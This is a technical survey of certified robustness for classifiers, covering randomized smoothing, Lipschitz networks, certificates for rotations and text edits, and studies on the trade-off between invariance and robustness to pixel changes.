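Randomized smoothing works with a classifier f of any architecture. It defines a new classifier g, which gives x the label that f most often gives to x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let A be this label and B the runner-up, and let pA and pB be the probabilities that f gives each label under this noise.

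Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance r. Among all classifiers that output A with probability pA around x, the one that suffers most outputs A exactly on one side of a plane at right angles to the move. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics about telling two distributions apart. The noise along the direction of the move is normal with standard deviation σ, so the plane lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The move brings the input closer to the plane by r, which lowers the probability of A to

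Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

By the same argument, the probability of B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Label A therefore stays ahead as long as

r < σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 1.28σ. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. If p(x) is the smoothed probability of a label, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for every f, so the constant depends only on the noise.

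For a neural network, pA usually has to be estimated from the labels of many noisy copies of the input. The program uses a lower bound on pA that has only a small probability, often 0.1%, of being too high. The number of copies limits the radius. With 10,000 copies, even if all of them get label A, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9993, and the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports MNIST results at σ = 0.25 that fit this limit. Basic smoothing had a certified accuracy of 93.8% at radius 0.25 and 69.0% at radius 0.75. SmoothMix, which trains the network specifically for smoothing, reached 96.9% at radius 0.75. Both fell to zero at radius 1, which is beyond the largest possible radius even with 100,000 copies, when it would be about 0.95.

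### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently perform best against Euclidean perturbations. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) states that Lipschitz methods perform best for the max norm on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

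*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the following accuracies for its own network and for BRONet, a Lipschitz network from 2025. The certificates are deterministic and use the Euclidean norm. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Data set and network | Unaltered images | Certified, radius 36/255 | Certified, radius 72/255 | Certified, radius 108/255 |
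|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

For the two CIFAR collections, the training data for both networks also included artificially generated images. LipNeXt is several times larger than BRONet, so its design may not account for the whole improvement. On the full ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% on unaltered images and 41.2% at radius 36/255. Another LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% on unaltered images and 22.4% at radius 1, where an earlier Lipschitz network reached 14.2%.

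These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of length 108/255 spread equally across them alters each by about 0.0076, or about two intensity levels in an 8-bit image.

LipNeXt uses cyclic shifts for part of its computation because they only reorder values, which preserves Euclidean length exactly. A convolution with a small filter preserves all distances only if the filter has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so the convolution is just a shift, possibly with a sign change. But LipNeXt also adds a learned number at each position, so the network as a whole may not be shift-invariant.

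Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 record of 74% accuracy under attack, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. They don't give a norm or radius, so the figure can't be compared directly with those in the table. Even for the same network and perturbation set, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Smoothing over the angle

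The smoothing argument also works for transformations whose parameters add. Suppose T_a transforms an input by an amount a, and

T_b(T_a(x)) = T_{a+b}(x).

Suppose the transformations satisfy T_b(T_a(x)) = T_{a+b}(x), as rotations of an ideal image about a fixed point do when the parameter is the angle. Let g(x) be the label that the classifier f most often gives to T_b(x) when b is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so that the noise is in the parameter rather than the pixels. If an attacker first transforms x by a, f receives T_{a+b}(x), so the attack only moves the mean of the random parameter from 0 to a.

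The derivation is then the same as before, with a single coordinate. The label of g is constant for all

|a| < σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 10°, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the limit is 5° × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 12.8°. The certificate covers every angle within this limit, and f need not be invariant or even continuous.

The certified range is measured from the original image, so repeated rotations do not extend it. If the range is 12.8° and the image has already been turned by 12°, the certificate guarantees the label for only another 0.8° in the same direction. A classifier can therefore have this certified range at an upright 6 and still distinguish a 6 from a 9.

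The proof uses the addition rule but does not need inverses. Blur amounts add too, but cannot be negative, so the random amount must come from a one-sided distribution. Suppose it is exponential with mean m. If the attacker first blurs the input by a, the total blur is at least a, and each total above a is e^{a/m} times as likely as before. In the worst case, f outputs A at every total below a. These totals had probability 1 − e^{−a/m} before the attack and have probability zero after it. The probability of A is therefore at least

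e^{a/m}(pA − 1 + e^{−a/m}) = 1 − e^{a/m}(1 − pA).

This is above one half if a < m ln(1/(2(1 − pA))), so pA = 0.9 certifies all additional blur up to 1.61m.

This proof also needs more than a group structure. Rotations and shifts of the plane together form a group, but combining two of them does not simply add their parameters. Turning the point (1, 0) by 90° and then moving it right by 1 gives (1, 1), but moving it first and then turning it gives (0, 2). The one-parameter argument therefore does not directly certify the label against an attack that combines rotations and shifts.

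### Correcting for interpolation

On a pixel grid, the addition rule holds only approximately. The two interpolated half-pixel shifts, described earlier, turn (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0) instead of (0, 1, 0, 0), an error of Euclidean length 0.61. If f labels these two signals differently, the smoothing proof no longer applies.

Combining a certificate for the angle with one for the pixels repairs the proof. Suppose that, for at least 98% of the random angles, the interpolation error has length at most E and f keeps its label under every change of length at most E. Interpolation can then lower the probability of A and raise that of B by at most 0.02 each. In the rotation example, this reduces the certified range from 12.8° to about 12.3°. The assumption must hold for every angle an attacker may use, so measuring the error at a few angles is not enough.

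Another repair covers the parameter range with a grid, without using the addition rule. Shifting (1, 0, 0, 0) by a fraction t of a pixel with linear interpolation gives (1 − t, t, 0, 0). Two such signals are √2 times as far apart as their values of t. If the grid points are t = 0, 0.1, …, 1, every shifted signal is within √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.071 of the signal at the nearest grid point. Eleven ordinary certificates of radius 0.071, one at each grid point and all for the same label, therefore certify every shift between 0 and 1.

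*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) distinguishes smoothing methods for particular transformations from methods that analyse the network's internal calculations. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) and the method of Fischer and colleagues use smoothing. DeepG, a deterministic method, encloses all the transformed images in a larger set and then bounds the network's output over that set.

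The shape of the enclosing set affects how tight the bounds are. For shifts between 0 and 0.1 pixels, with intervals, the first pixel can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1 and the second anywhere between 0 and 0.1. This includes the point (1, 0.1, 0, 0), which no shift produces. Adding the linear constraint that the two values sum to 1 excludes this point and tightens the bounds.

### Extending a ball along orbits

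If a network is exactly invariant, a certificate for a ball of inputs also covers the ball's transformed copies. Schuchardt and Günnemann applied this to smoothed classifiers for point clouds.

The first step is to show that smoothing preserves the invariance of the classifier f. Let R rotate every point in a point cloud x, and let n be Gaussian noise with equal variance in every coordinate. Rotating the noise does not change its distribution, so f(Rx + n) has the same label probabilities as f(Rx + Rn) = f(R(x + n)) = f(x + n). The same argument works for reflections and reorderings. For translations, f(x + t + n) = f(x + n) follows directly from the invariance of f.

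The translation certificate subtracts the average displacement of the points and measures what remains. Suppose two points on a line move from 0 and 1 to 5 and 6.2. Their displacements are 5 and 5.2, and subtracting the average of 5.1 leaves −0.1 and 0.1. The remaining distance is 0.14, compared with an ordinary distance of 7.2.

Schuchardt and Günnemann then found that rotation invariance can strengthen the guarantee further, because the worst-case classifier in the ordinary proof, which divides the inputs by a plane, is not rotation-invariant. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.8 and a cloud of Euclidean length 0.01, they could certify changes in the cloud's scale up to a distance of 0.73 instead of 0.4. Translation invariance does not strengthen the guarantee further if one knows only pA and the invariance.

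This improvement mattered only when the noise was large compared with the cloud. Real point clouds were much larger, with average lengths of 10.67 for MNIST and 19.17 for ModelNet40. In one experiment, Schuchardt and Günnemann added a random perturbation of length 0.1 to each cloud and rotated it by up to 10°, with σ = 0.1. The improved certificate covered no samples that the simpler orbit certificate missed.

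Both orbit-aware methods were far better than ordinary smoothing in this experiment. The share of samples with an ordinary certificate fell almost to zero at 2°, while the share with an orbit-aware certificate hardly changed up to 10°. A 2° rotation moves an MNIST cloud of average length by about 0.37, which is more than the 0.32 that an ordinary certificate can reach with σ = 0.1 and 10,000 noise samples.

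Their networks centred each point cloud, aligned it by principal component analysis and averaged the scores over the possible poses. Small noise can change these poses abruptly, but the smoothing proof doesn't require f to be continuous. Smoothing over an angle works even if f is not invariant, but it certifies only a range of rotations of one image and does not also cover arbitrary pixel changes.

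### Edit distance for texts

Certificates can also use a distance between inputs instead of a set of transformations. For text, one such distance is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions or substitutions of tokens (words or parts of words) needed to turn one text into another. Like "within ε of", the relation "within five edits of" is not the orbit relation of any group.

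A smoothed text classifier can delete tokens at random instead of adding noise. Suppose it deletes each token independently with probability 0.9 and takes the majority label of many shortened texts. If an attacker substitutes k tokens and we delete the same positions from the original and altered texts, the shortened texts are identical whenever all k substituted tokens are deleted, which happens with probability 0.9ᵏ. The probability that a shortened text receives a given label can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

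If label A has probability 0.95 on the original text, it has probability at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.54 after five substitutions. After six, the bound is 0.48, which does not guarantee a majority. Similar calculations for insertions and deletions show that the label stays the same under any mixture of five edits. The proof compares random versions of two texts and does not need a map defined on all texts.

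*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with text length, since long texts often remain recognisable after heavier deletion. For example, a rule that keeps 20 tokens on average deletes 80% of a 100-token text and 95% of a 400-token text. An insertion therefore changes the deletion rate, so the proof has to compare texts with different rates. For each possible combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, the algorithm calculates a lower bound on the probability of the current label and an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up.

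The experiments covered restaurant and other business reviews, film reviews, spam and unreliable news, using 1,000 shortened copies of a text for each prediction and 4,000 for each certificate. Compared with earlier methods, including one with a fixed deletion rate, the average certified radius rose by more than 50%, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most 2%. The median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The number of possible texts multiplies with every additional edit, so even a small increase in radius greatly increases this count.

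Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning. Inserting the word "not" can reverse a review's meaning, and a correct classifier should then change its label. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but may change almost every word, which would put it far outside the certified distance.

### The cost and reliability of certificates

Smoothing requires running the network many times for each input. Hu and colleagues put the usual number at thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and note that most studies therefore certify no more than 1,000 test images. Cullen and colleagues point out that the runs can be done in parallel and need little more memory than the network itself. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tests a faster method on small computers, with sample sizes of up to 100,000 on an NVIDIA Jetson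 and 10,000 on a Raspberry Pi.

A program can also implement a correct proof incorrectly. The power method, a common way to estimate how much a layer can lengthen a vector, approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early underestimates the Lipschitz constant L and makes the certified radius too large. For example, using 1.9 when the true constant is 2 enlarges the radius by about 5%.

Brau and colleagues describe a more serious failure in GloRo, a method for Lipschitz networks. Its reference implementation contained errors, and in a demonstration it certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at ε = 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. A formally verified certifier, whose own code has a computer-checked proof, exposed the errors.

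Certificates generally apply to one input at a time, since only a constant classifier can be robust at every image. GloRo avoids this limitation by letting the classifier abstain. It adds an output whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2Lε, and the classifier abstains when this score is highest. Any two inputs within ε of each other then have the same label, or the classifier abstains on at least one of them. A chain of small changes from a cat to a dog must therefore pass through images on which the classifier abstains.

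### Whether certification provides security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, because a certificate shows only that a label is stable. The label may still be wrong, and even an adversarial example can have a certificate. Their example is a random classifier that ignores its input and outputs one label with probability 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, although the classifier is useless. Brau and colleagues also distinguish stability from correctness. A certified ball may even contain images that people would label differently.

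Cullen and colleagues conclude from this that a certificate does not reveal whether someone has altered the input. That is true, but a certificate can still rule out a successful attack if there is a known limit on the attacker. Suppose a received image has a certified radius of 0.3 and the attacker can move an image by at most 0.2. The original then lies inside the certified ball, so it has the same label as the received image, although that label may still be wrong. If the attacker can move an image by 0.5, the certificate does not guarantee that the two labels match. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers with a known limit, so the disagreement is mainly about whether real attackers stay within such a limit.

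An attacker may use a kind of change that the certificate does not cover. In 3,072 dimensions, the largest max-norm ball that fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 108/255 around the same image has a radius of about 2/255. A Euclidean certificate of that size therefore does not cover all changes within the common max-norm limit of 8/255. It also does not generally cover rotations and shifts, which can change many pixels by large amounts.

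Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the certified ball when searching for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also worry that the word "guarantee" may lead organisations to neglect other protections.

Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their position. The first is that even partial protection improves security. They accept this in principle but expect overconfidence to outweigh the benefit in practice. The second is that certificates are still research tools for specialists, who understand their limits. They reply that people without this knowledge will also come to rely on certificates and may overestimate what certificates cover. Both replies depend on how users behave, and Cullen and colleagues support them mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about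 personal data that companies can also use as advertising.

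## When invariance removes information or narrows margins

If the perturbation set of an image contains images of another class, a classifier that gives the whole set one label gets some of them wrong. Even when the true label is constant on every perturbation set, making a classifier invariant under a group may move its decision boundary closer to the data, so that smaller pixel changes cause errors. A better perturbation set would fix the wrong labels, but moving the boundary away from the data requires a different classifier.

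### Sensitivity and invariance

Let x be a test image that a classifier f labels correctly, and let x* be an image within distance ε of it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define two ways in which x* can be an adversarial example:

- It is sensitivity-based if f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that the true label has stayed the same.
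- It is invariance-based if f(x*) = f(x) but the true label has changed to another valid label.

The photographs that AlexNet mistook for ostriches are sensitivity-based adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues created an invariance-based example by changing 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, while robust networks still labelled it 3.

Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019. They looked for images with different true labels that produce the same output at an intermediate layer, and found that this excessive invariance is common in ordinary networks. They set no limit on how much the images could differ, but Tramèr and colleagues need the limit ε because they study the final label. Without it, any 8 that f labels 3 would count as an invariance-based version of every 3.

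These errors can occur even when the data satisfy the separation condition for norm balls. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, the true label is A below 0.3 and B above it, and the data points are 0.1 and 0.9. For ε = 0.35, the two points are more than 2ε apart, so the classifier that picks the class of the nearest data point is accurate and robust at both. But this classifier switches labels at 0.5, so it labels 0.4 as A, although 0.4 is in the ball around 0.1 and its true label is B. Separation guarantees that some classifier is constant on every ball, but the true label may still vary within a ball.

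### Changing a digit inside a certified ball

Tramèr and colleagues tested for these errors on MNIST, which they considered the only image dataset on which researchers had trained networks to withstand large perturbations. For each test digit x, a program took training images of a different digit and rotated them by up to 20°, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, and sheared and resized them. It chose the version closest to x and moved each pixel of x towards it by at most ε. The search resembles measuring the aligned distance from x to another class, but it covers a limited range of transformations instead of a whole group.

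The program does not use a network, so the same altered images can test any classifier. It produced 100 images for each value of ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Largest change to a pixel | Altered by | Images with a new label |
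|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

MNIST meets the separation condition at ε = 0.3, because 2ε = 0.6 is less than 0.737, the smallest distance between training images of different classes. As in the interval example, the balls still contain images of other classes. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the dataset leaves out many images that people can read.

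They then tested a network whose robustness was certified at ε = 0.4 for 87% of the MNIST test digits. On the 100 images the program made at that ε, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

These figures depend more on the choice of ball than on anything specific to the network. People changed their label on 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so any classifier that always kept the original label would agree with them on about 63% and 12%. The certificate is mathematically correct, since the network's label is constant on the balls. But the 87% measures agreement with the original image's label, even for altered images that people read as another digit.

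Ordinary networks did better on the altered images, though not well. The next table covers only images that people had relabelled, and gives the share for which each network predicted the new label. Binary-ABS is an earlier defence that keeps 60% accuracy under standard attacks at ε = 0.4.

| Network | Agreement, ε = 0.3 | Agreement, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training with ε = 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
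| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |

Each column is based on a few dozen images at most, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In a further experiment that supports the pattern, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against increasingly large perturbations, and the networks agreed with people less often as ε grew. Even training with ε below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable to these images than no adversarial training did.

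The training also did harm at perturbation sizes larger than those it protected against. A network trained with ε = 0.3 had 92% accuracy under ordinary attacks of that size, but only 7% at 0.4. Yet training with ε = 0.2 made a network worse than an ordinary one on invariance-based examples at 0.3 and above.

For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite work on CIFAR-10 in which changes of 25/255 per pixel reliably fool people and changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. Both are more than three times the common limit of 8/255. Euclidean balls have a clearer problem with small objects. Replacing a goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple is a change of length 19, but random noise of the same length is imperceptible, so any ball large enough to include all such noise also includes the pineapple image.

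### Features that are too robust

A network can learn to ignore changes that matter and still do well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small artificial task. In a simplified version, each input has two coordinates. The first, x₁, is ½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second, x₂, is 1 or −1 and has no essential connection with the label, but its sign matches that of x₁ in 99% of the collected data.

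A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ is always right and withstands any change smaller than ½ per coordinate. One that uses the sign of x₂ is right on 99% of the data and withstands changes of up to 0.99. With ε = 0.9, a benchmark that scores perturbed inputs against their original labels gives the x₂ classifier a robust accuracy of 99% and the x₁ classifier zero. But moving x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1 changes the true label without changing the x₂ classifier's prediction.

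MNIST seems to contain such features. Within the dataset, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, and it still has predictive value after changes of 0.4 per pixel. It is presumably a poor guide to whether an arbitrary drawing shows an 8.

If designers know that the label should not depend on x₂, they can randomise x₂ in the training data, which leaves x₁ as the only useful feature. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by training against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts a digit before changing its pixels. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained for large ε still did so less often than an ordinary network. High robust accuracy at large ε also became harder to reach, as one would expect if transformed copies of different digits lie close together.

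### The alignment lemma

Replacing the norm with a distance that matches human judgement might avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Their proof concerns distances aligned with the true label, meaning that every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class.

Suppose we have an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class. We can classify a new input x by giving it the label of the nearest example. The example from x's own class is closer than all the others by definition, so the answer is always correct. Conversely, if we have a perfect classifier, we can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise.

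In this construction, the inputs at distance 0 from x are the orbit of x under the group of all bijections that preserve the true label, which is just as hard to write down.

By the lemma, a distance that separates the classes perfectly already contains the solution to the task, so we can't expect a formal specification of that distance to be an easy first step towards building a classifier.

The lemma still allows useful partial specifications, because they require much less than alignment. On the interval with the true boundary at 0.3, the usual distance is not aligned, since 0.25 has label A but is closer to 0.35, which has label B, than to 0, which has label A. Yet the ball of radius 0.1 around 0.1 contains only inputs with label A, so requiring a constant label there is correct. People can check that a small ball contains only readable 3s, or that shifting a digit preserves its label,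 without a program that classifies every image. The lemma also does not cover distances that are aligned only on most inputs.

Tramèr and colleagues also argue that no norm-ball requirement prevents both kinds of adversarial example when the distance is misaligned. Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of another class. A classifier that is robust at a radius above ε*(x) must make an invariance-based error. One that is robust only at a smaller radius can still misclassify inputs outside that radius that share x's label. However, a classifier that always gives the true label makes neither error, so reducing one kind does not logically require more of the other. The evidence that training reduces one kind while increasing the other comes from the MNIST experiments.

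### One bright pixel against one dark pixel

Singla and colleagues studied a case in which invariance suits the task and still reduces robustness. The images have d pixels and a grey background with value 0. One class consists of an image with a single bright pixel of value c, and the other of an image with a dark pixel of value −c in the same place. Here the margin means the distance from each image to the decision boundary. (Singla and colleagues use the full gap between the classes, which is twice as large.)

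If the special pixel is the first, the linear score x₁ separates the images. Its boundary, x₁ = 0, is at distance c from each. No classifier can have a larger margin at both images, because they are 2c apart.

A shift-invariant linear score must give every pixel the same weight. With weights of 1/√d, the weight vector has length 1, so the score equals the signed distance to the boundary:

s(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d)/√d.

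The bright image scores c/√d and the dark image scores −c/√d. The best threshold is zero, halfway between them, so the margin is c/√d. For 784 pixels, the margin is c/28.

An attacker can move the bright image across the boundary by lowering every pixel by slightly more than c/d. With c = 1 and d = 784, that is about 0.0013 per pixel, less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so the altered image looks the same. To cross the boundary of the unconstrained score x₁, the attacker has to erase the bright pixel, which leaves plain grey.

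### An invariant rule with a wide margin

Invariance alone does not imply the small margin. Under cyclic shifts, the orbit of the bright image contains every image with one pixel of value c, and the orbit of the dark image contains every image with one pixel of value −c. An image from one orbit is 2c from an image in the other if these pixels are in the same place, and √(c² + c²) = √2·c away otherwise. The orbits are therefore √2·c apart, and the classifier that picks the nearest orbit has a margin of c/√2.

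That classifier has a simple form. The squared distance from x to the image with value c at position i is ‖x‖² − 2c·xᵢ + c², which is smallest at the brightest pixel. For the dark orbit, it is ‖x‖² + 2c·xᵢ + c², which is smallest at the darkest pixel. The bright orbit is closer exactly when

max(x) + min(x) > 0.

Shifting an image changes neither its maximum nor its minimum, so the rule is invariant. To reverse the rule's answer on the bright image, an attacker has to lower the bright pixel and another pixel by c/2 each, a change of length c/√2. No invariant classifier can have a larger margin on both orbits, because they are only √2·c apart.

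Invariance therefore divides the best possible margin by about 1.4, however many pixels there are. For 784 pixels, using a linear boundary divides it by a further 20. A convolutional network can represent the better rule with one filter that copies the image, one that reverses its sign, and global max pooling. Subtracting the second pooled output from the first gives max(x) − max(−x) = max(x) + min(x).

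Singla and colleagues show why some networks learn the worse rule. They consider infinitely wide two-layer networks without bias terms, trained on an image x with label 1 and its negative −x with label −1. By symmetry, the network's score for a new image z is a multiple of K(z, x) − K(z, −x), where K is the network's kernel. For a fully connected network, this difference is linear in z because the nonlinear parts cancel, as in ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. The resulting decision boundary has margin c.

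The convolutional version averages such differences over all pairs of patches in the two images. The average is still linear in z and is also shift-invariant, so it depends only on the sum of the pixels. Its margin is c/√d. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly in an experiment with c = 1, where fooling the fully connected network took a change of length close to 1 and fooling the convolutional one took about 1/√d. The proof covers only two training images and average pooling, so the boundary can differ with other data or another form of pooling.

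### Shift invariance on larger data sets

Singla and colleagues then looked for the same effect in realistic settings. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, fully connected and shift-invariant networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images. The fully connected networks were more accurate under attack, especially at large ε, but their predictions stayed the same under a random shift only 16% to 21% of the time.

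The most controlled test varied the padding of one design. Each network had 1,000 filters as large as the whole MNIST image, and padding the image with wrapped-around copies of itself meant the filters were applied at more positions. The network without padding was fully connected and predicted the same label after 18% of random shifts, compared with 98% for the network with 28 pixels of padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust.

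Comparisons between well-known designs gave similar results but are harder to interpret, because the networks differ in many ways besides shift invariance. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet kept its label under 35% of shifts, and several ResNets did so under more than 75%. The ResNets were more accurate on unaltered images, but AlexNet lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger.

The effect can also reverse, as it did in two tasks using artificial signals with 2,000 values each. In the first task, each class contained n random signals at right angles to one another. In the second, one class contained waves with odd frequencies and the other contained waves with even frequencies. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the change needed to fool each network.

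| Signals and network | 50 signals per class | 100 signals per class | 200 signals per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, shift-invariant | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, shift-invariant | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

Shift invariance made the network less robust for random signals and more robust for waves. The shifted copies of a single random signal span all 2,000 dimensions, whereas every shift of a wave is a combination of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. Requiring invariance therefore adds many new directions to the random classes and none to the wave classes.

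A third task suggests that these directions matter mainly because they can bring the classes closer together. Singla and colleagues gave all signals in a class a shared component, which pushed the classes apart without reducing the number of directions. With 200 signals per class, the change needed to fool a fully connected network grew from 0.060 to 0.170. They call their explanation tentative.

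### Training on rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, argue that robustness to rotations and shifts inevitably conflicts with robustness to pixel changes. Their theorem concerns artificial data in which each input has a coordinate x₀, which equals the label (1 or −1) with probability p, and d noisy coordinates. The averages of the noisy coordinates follow a pattern of signs for one label and the opposite pattern for the other. The transformations shift the noisy coordinates cyclically and leave x₀ in place.

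The theorem applies to any classifier whose accuracy is at least 1 − η under every attack that changes each coordinate by at most 4/√d. If p is near ½ and η is near 0, the classifier's accuracy after a random shift by a multiple of m places is close to 1 − m/d. For m = d/2, the accuracy is about ½, which is no better than guessing.

However, no classifier satisfies the theorem's condition in that case. An attack of size 4/√d can turn the noisy coordinates of one label into those of the other, and Kamath and colleagues use this to prove that accuracy on unaltered inputs is at most ηp/(1 − p). That accuracy must also be at least 1 − η, because an attacker can leave the input unchanged. Together, the bounds give η ≥ 1 − p, so no classifier has a robust accuracy above p.

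The rule that outputs the sign of x₀ reaches this limit if d is more than 16, because the attack is then too small to change the sign. Shifts do not move x₀, so the rule's accuracy after any shift is also p. The most robust classifier for these data can therefore be perfectly shift-invariant, so the example does not show that robustness and shift invariance must conflict.

The experiments of Kamath and colleagues are stronger evidence. They trained ordinary and quarter-turn-equivariant networks on images rotated by random angles up to a limit θ, and raised θ from 0° to 180°. Training on larger rotations made both types more invariant to rotation but also easier to fool with PGD, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient within a norm ball. On CIFAR-10, PGD with ε = 2/255 changed the predicted label on more than half of the test images for an ordinary network trained on all angles. Results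 were similar for shifts and on three other image datasets.

Networks adversarially trained against larger pixel changes withstood PGD better but changed their predictions more often under random rotations and shifts. Training on shifted images first did not solve the problem, because later training on attacked images undid the gain in shift invariance.

The networks in the rotation experiments had no adversarial training, so they were already fragile. Most of the results also measure how often the predicted label changed, not how often it was wrong, although a check on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend in accuracy. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) tested training against both kinds of attack together. Its best method did worse than networks specialised for one kind, except against an attack that combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts. These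 results show that joint training is difficult, but they do not prove that a better classifier is impossible.

### Equivariant layers as a defence

Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, rotation- and scale-equivariant layers improved robustness without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network was 2.5% accurate under a PGD attack with ε = 0.01. Adding a scale-equivariant branch raised accuracy to 21.3%, a rotation-equivariant branch to 24.7%, and both branches to 29.6%.

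They also built a ten-layer network in which every convolution is equivariant to quarter turns, and compared it with an adversarially trained ordinary network. The table gives accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

| ε | Ordinary network, adversarial training | Equivariant network, no adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.02 | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| 0.03 | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 42.1% | 37.8% |

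Against FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, the equivariant network was slightly ahead of the adversarially trained one at ε = 0.03 and 0.05. Because the equivariant network was not trained on attacked images, results this close to adversarial training need confirmation with other attacks. FGSM and PGD both follow the network's gradient, so they can miss adversarial examples when the gradient doesn't reliably show which changes to the input would cause an error.

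The benefit also depended on the images. Wang and colleagues attacked five networks with ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur, fog and other damage. The ordinary network averaged 7.3% accuracy and the one with a rotation-equivariant branch averaged 13.6%. The other three equivariant designs averaged about 3%, including the one with both branches, which had been the most robust on undamaged images.

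The theoretical part of the paper proves less than its conclusion suggests. If a group preserves lengths, as rotations do, an invariant network's gradient has the same length at every point of an orbit. The network is then equally sensitive to small changes at an image and at its rotated copies, but that sensitivity may be high. The sum-of-pixels score, for example, is equally sensitive at all cyclic shifts of an image, yet its margin is only c/√d. Wang and colleagues note that equivariant networks remain susceptible to changes that move an input off its orbit, and an attacker restricted to a norm ball can make such changes.

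They also claim tighter "certified" bounds under CLEVER, which computes a robustness radius by dividing the top score's lead by an estimate of how fast that lead can change nearby. A certificate needs a proven upper bound on that rate, but CLEVER estimates it from sampled gradients. The estimate can be too low, which makes the radius too large. The same error occurs when the power method stops early.

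### Comparing the studies

The three studies changed different things, so their results can all hold.

| Study | What varied | Baseline | Attacks | Robustness to pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | shift invariance of the design | fully connected or less invariant networks | PGD, Euclidean and max norm | usually lower, higher for waves |
| Kamath and colleagues | range of rotations and shifts in training | same design, smaller range | PGD, max norm | lower |
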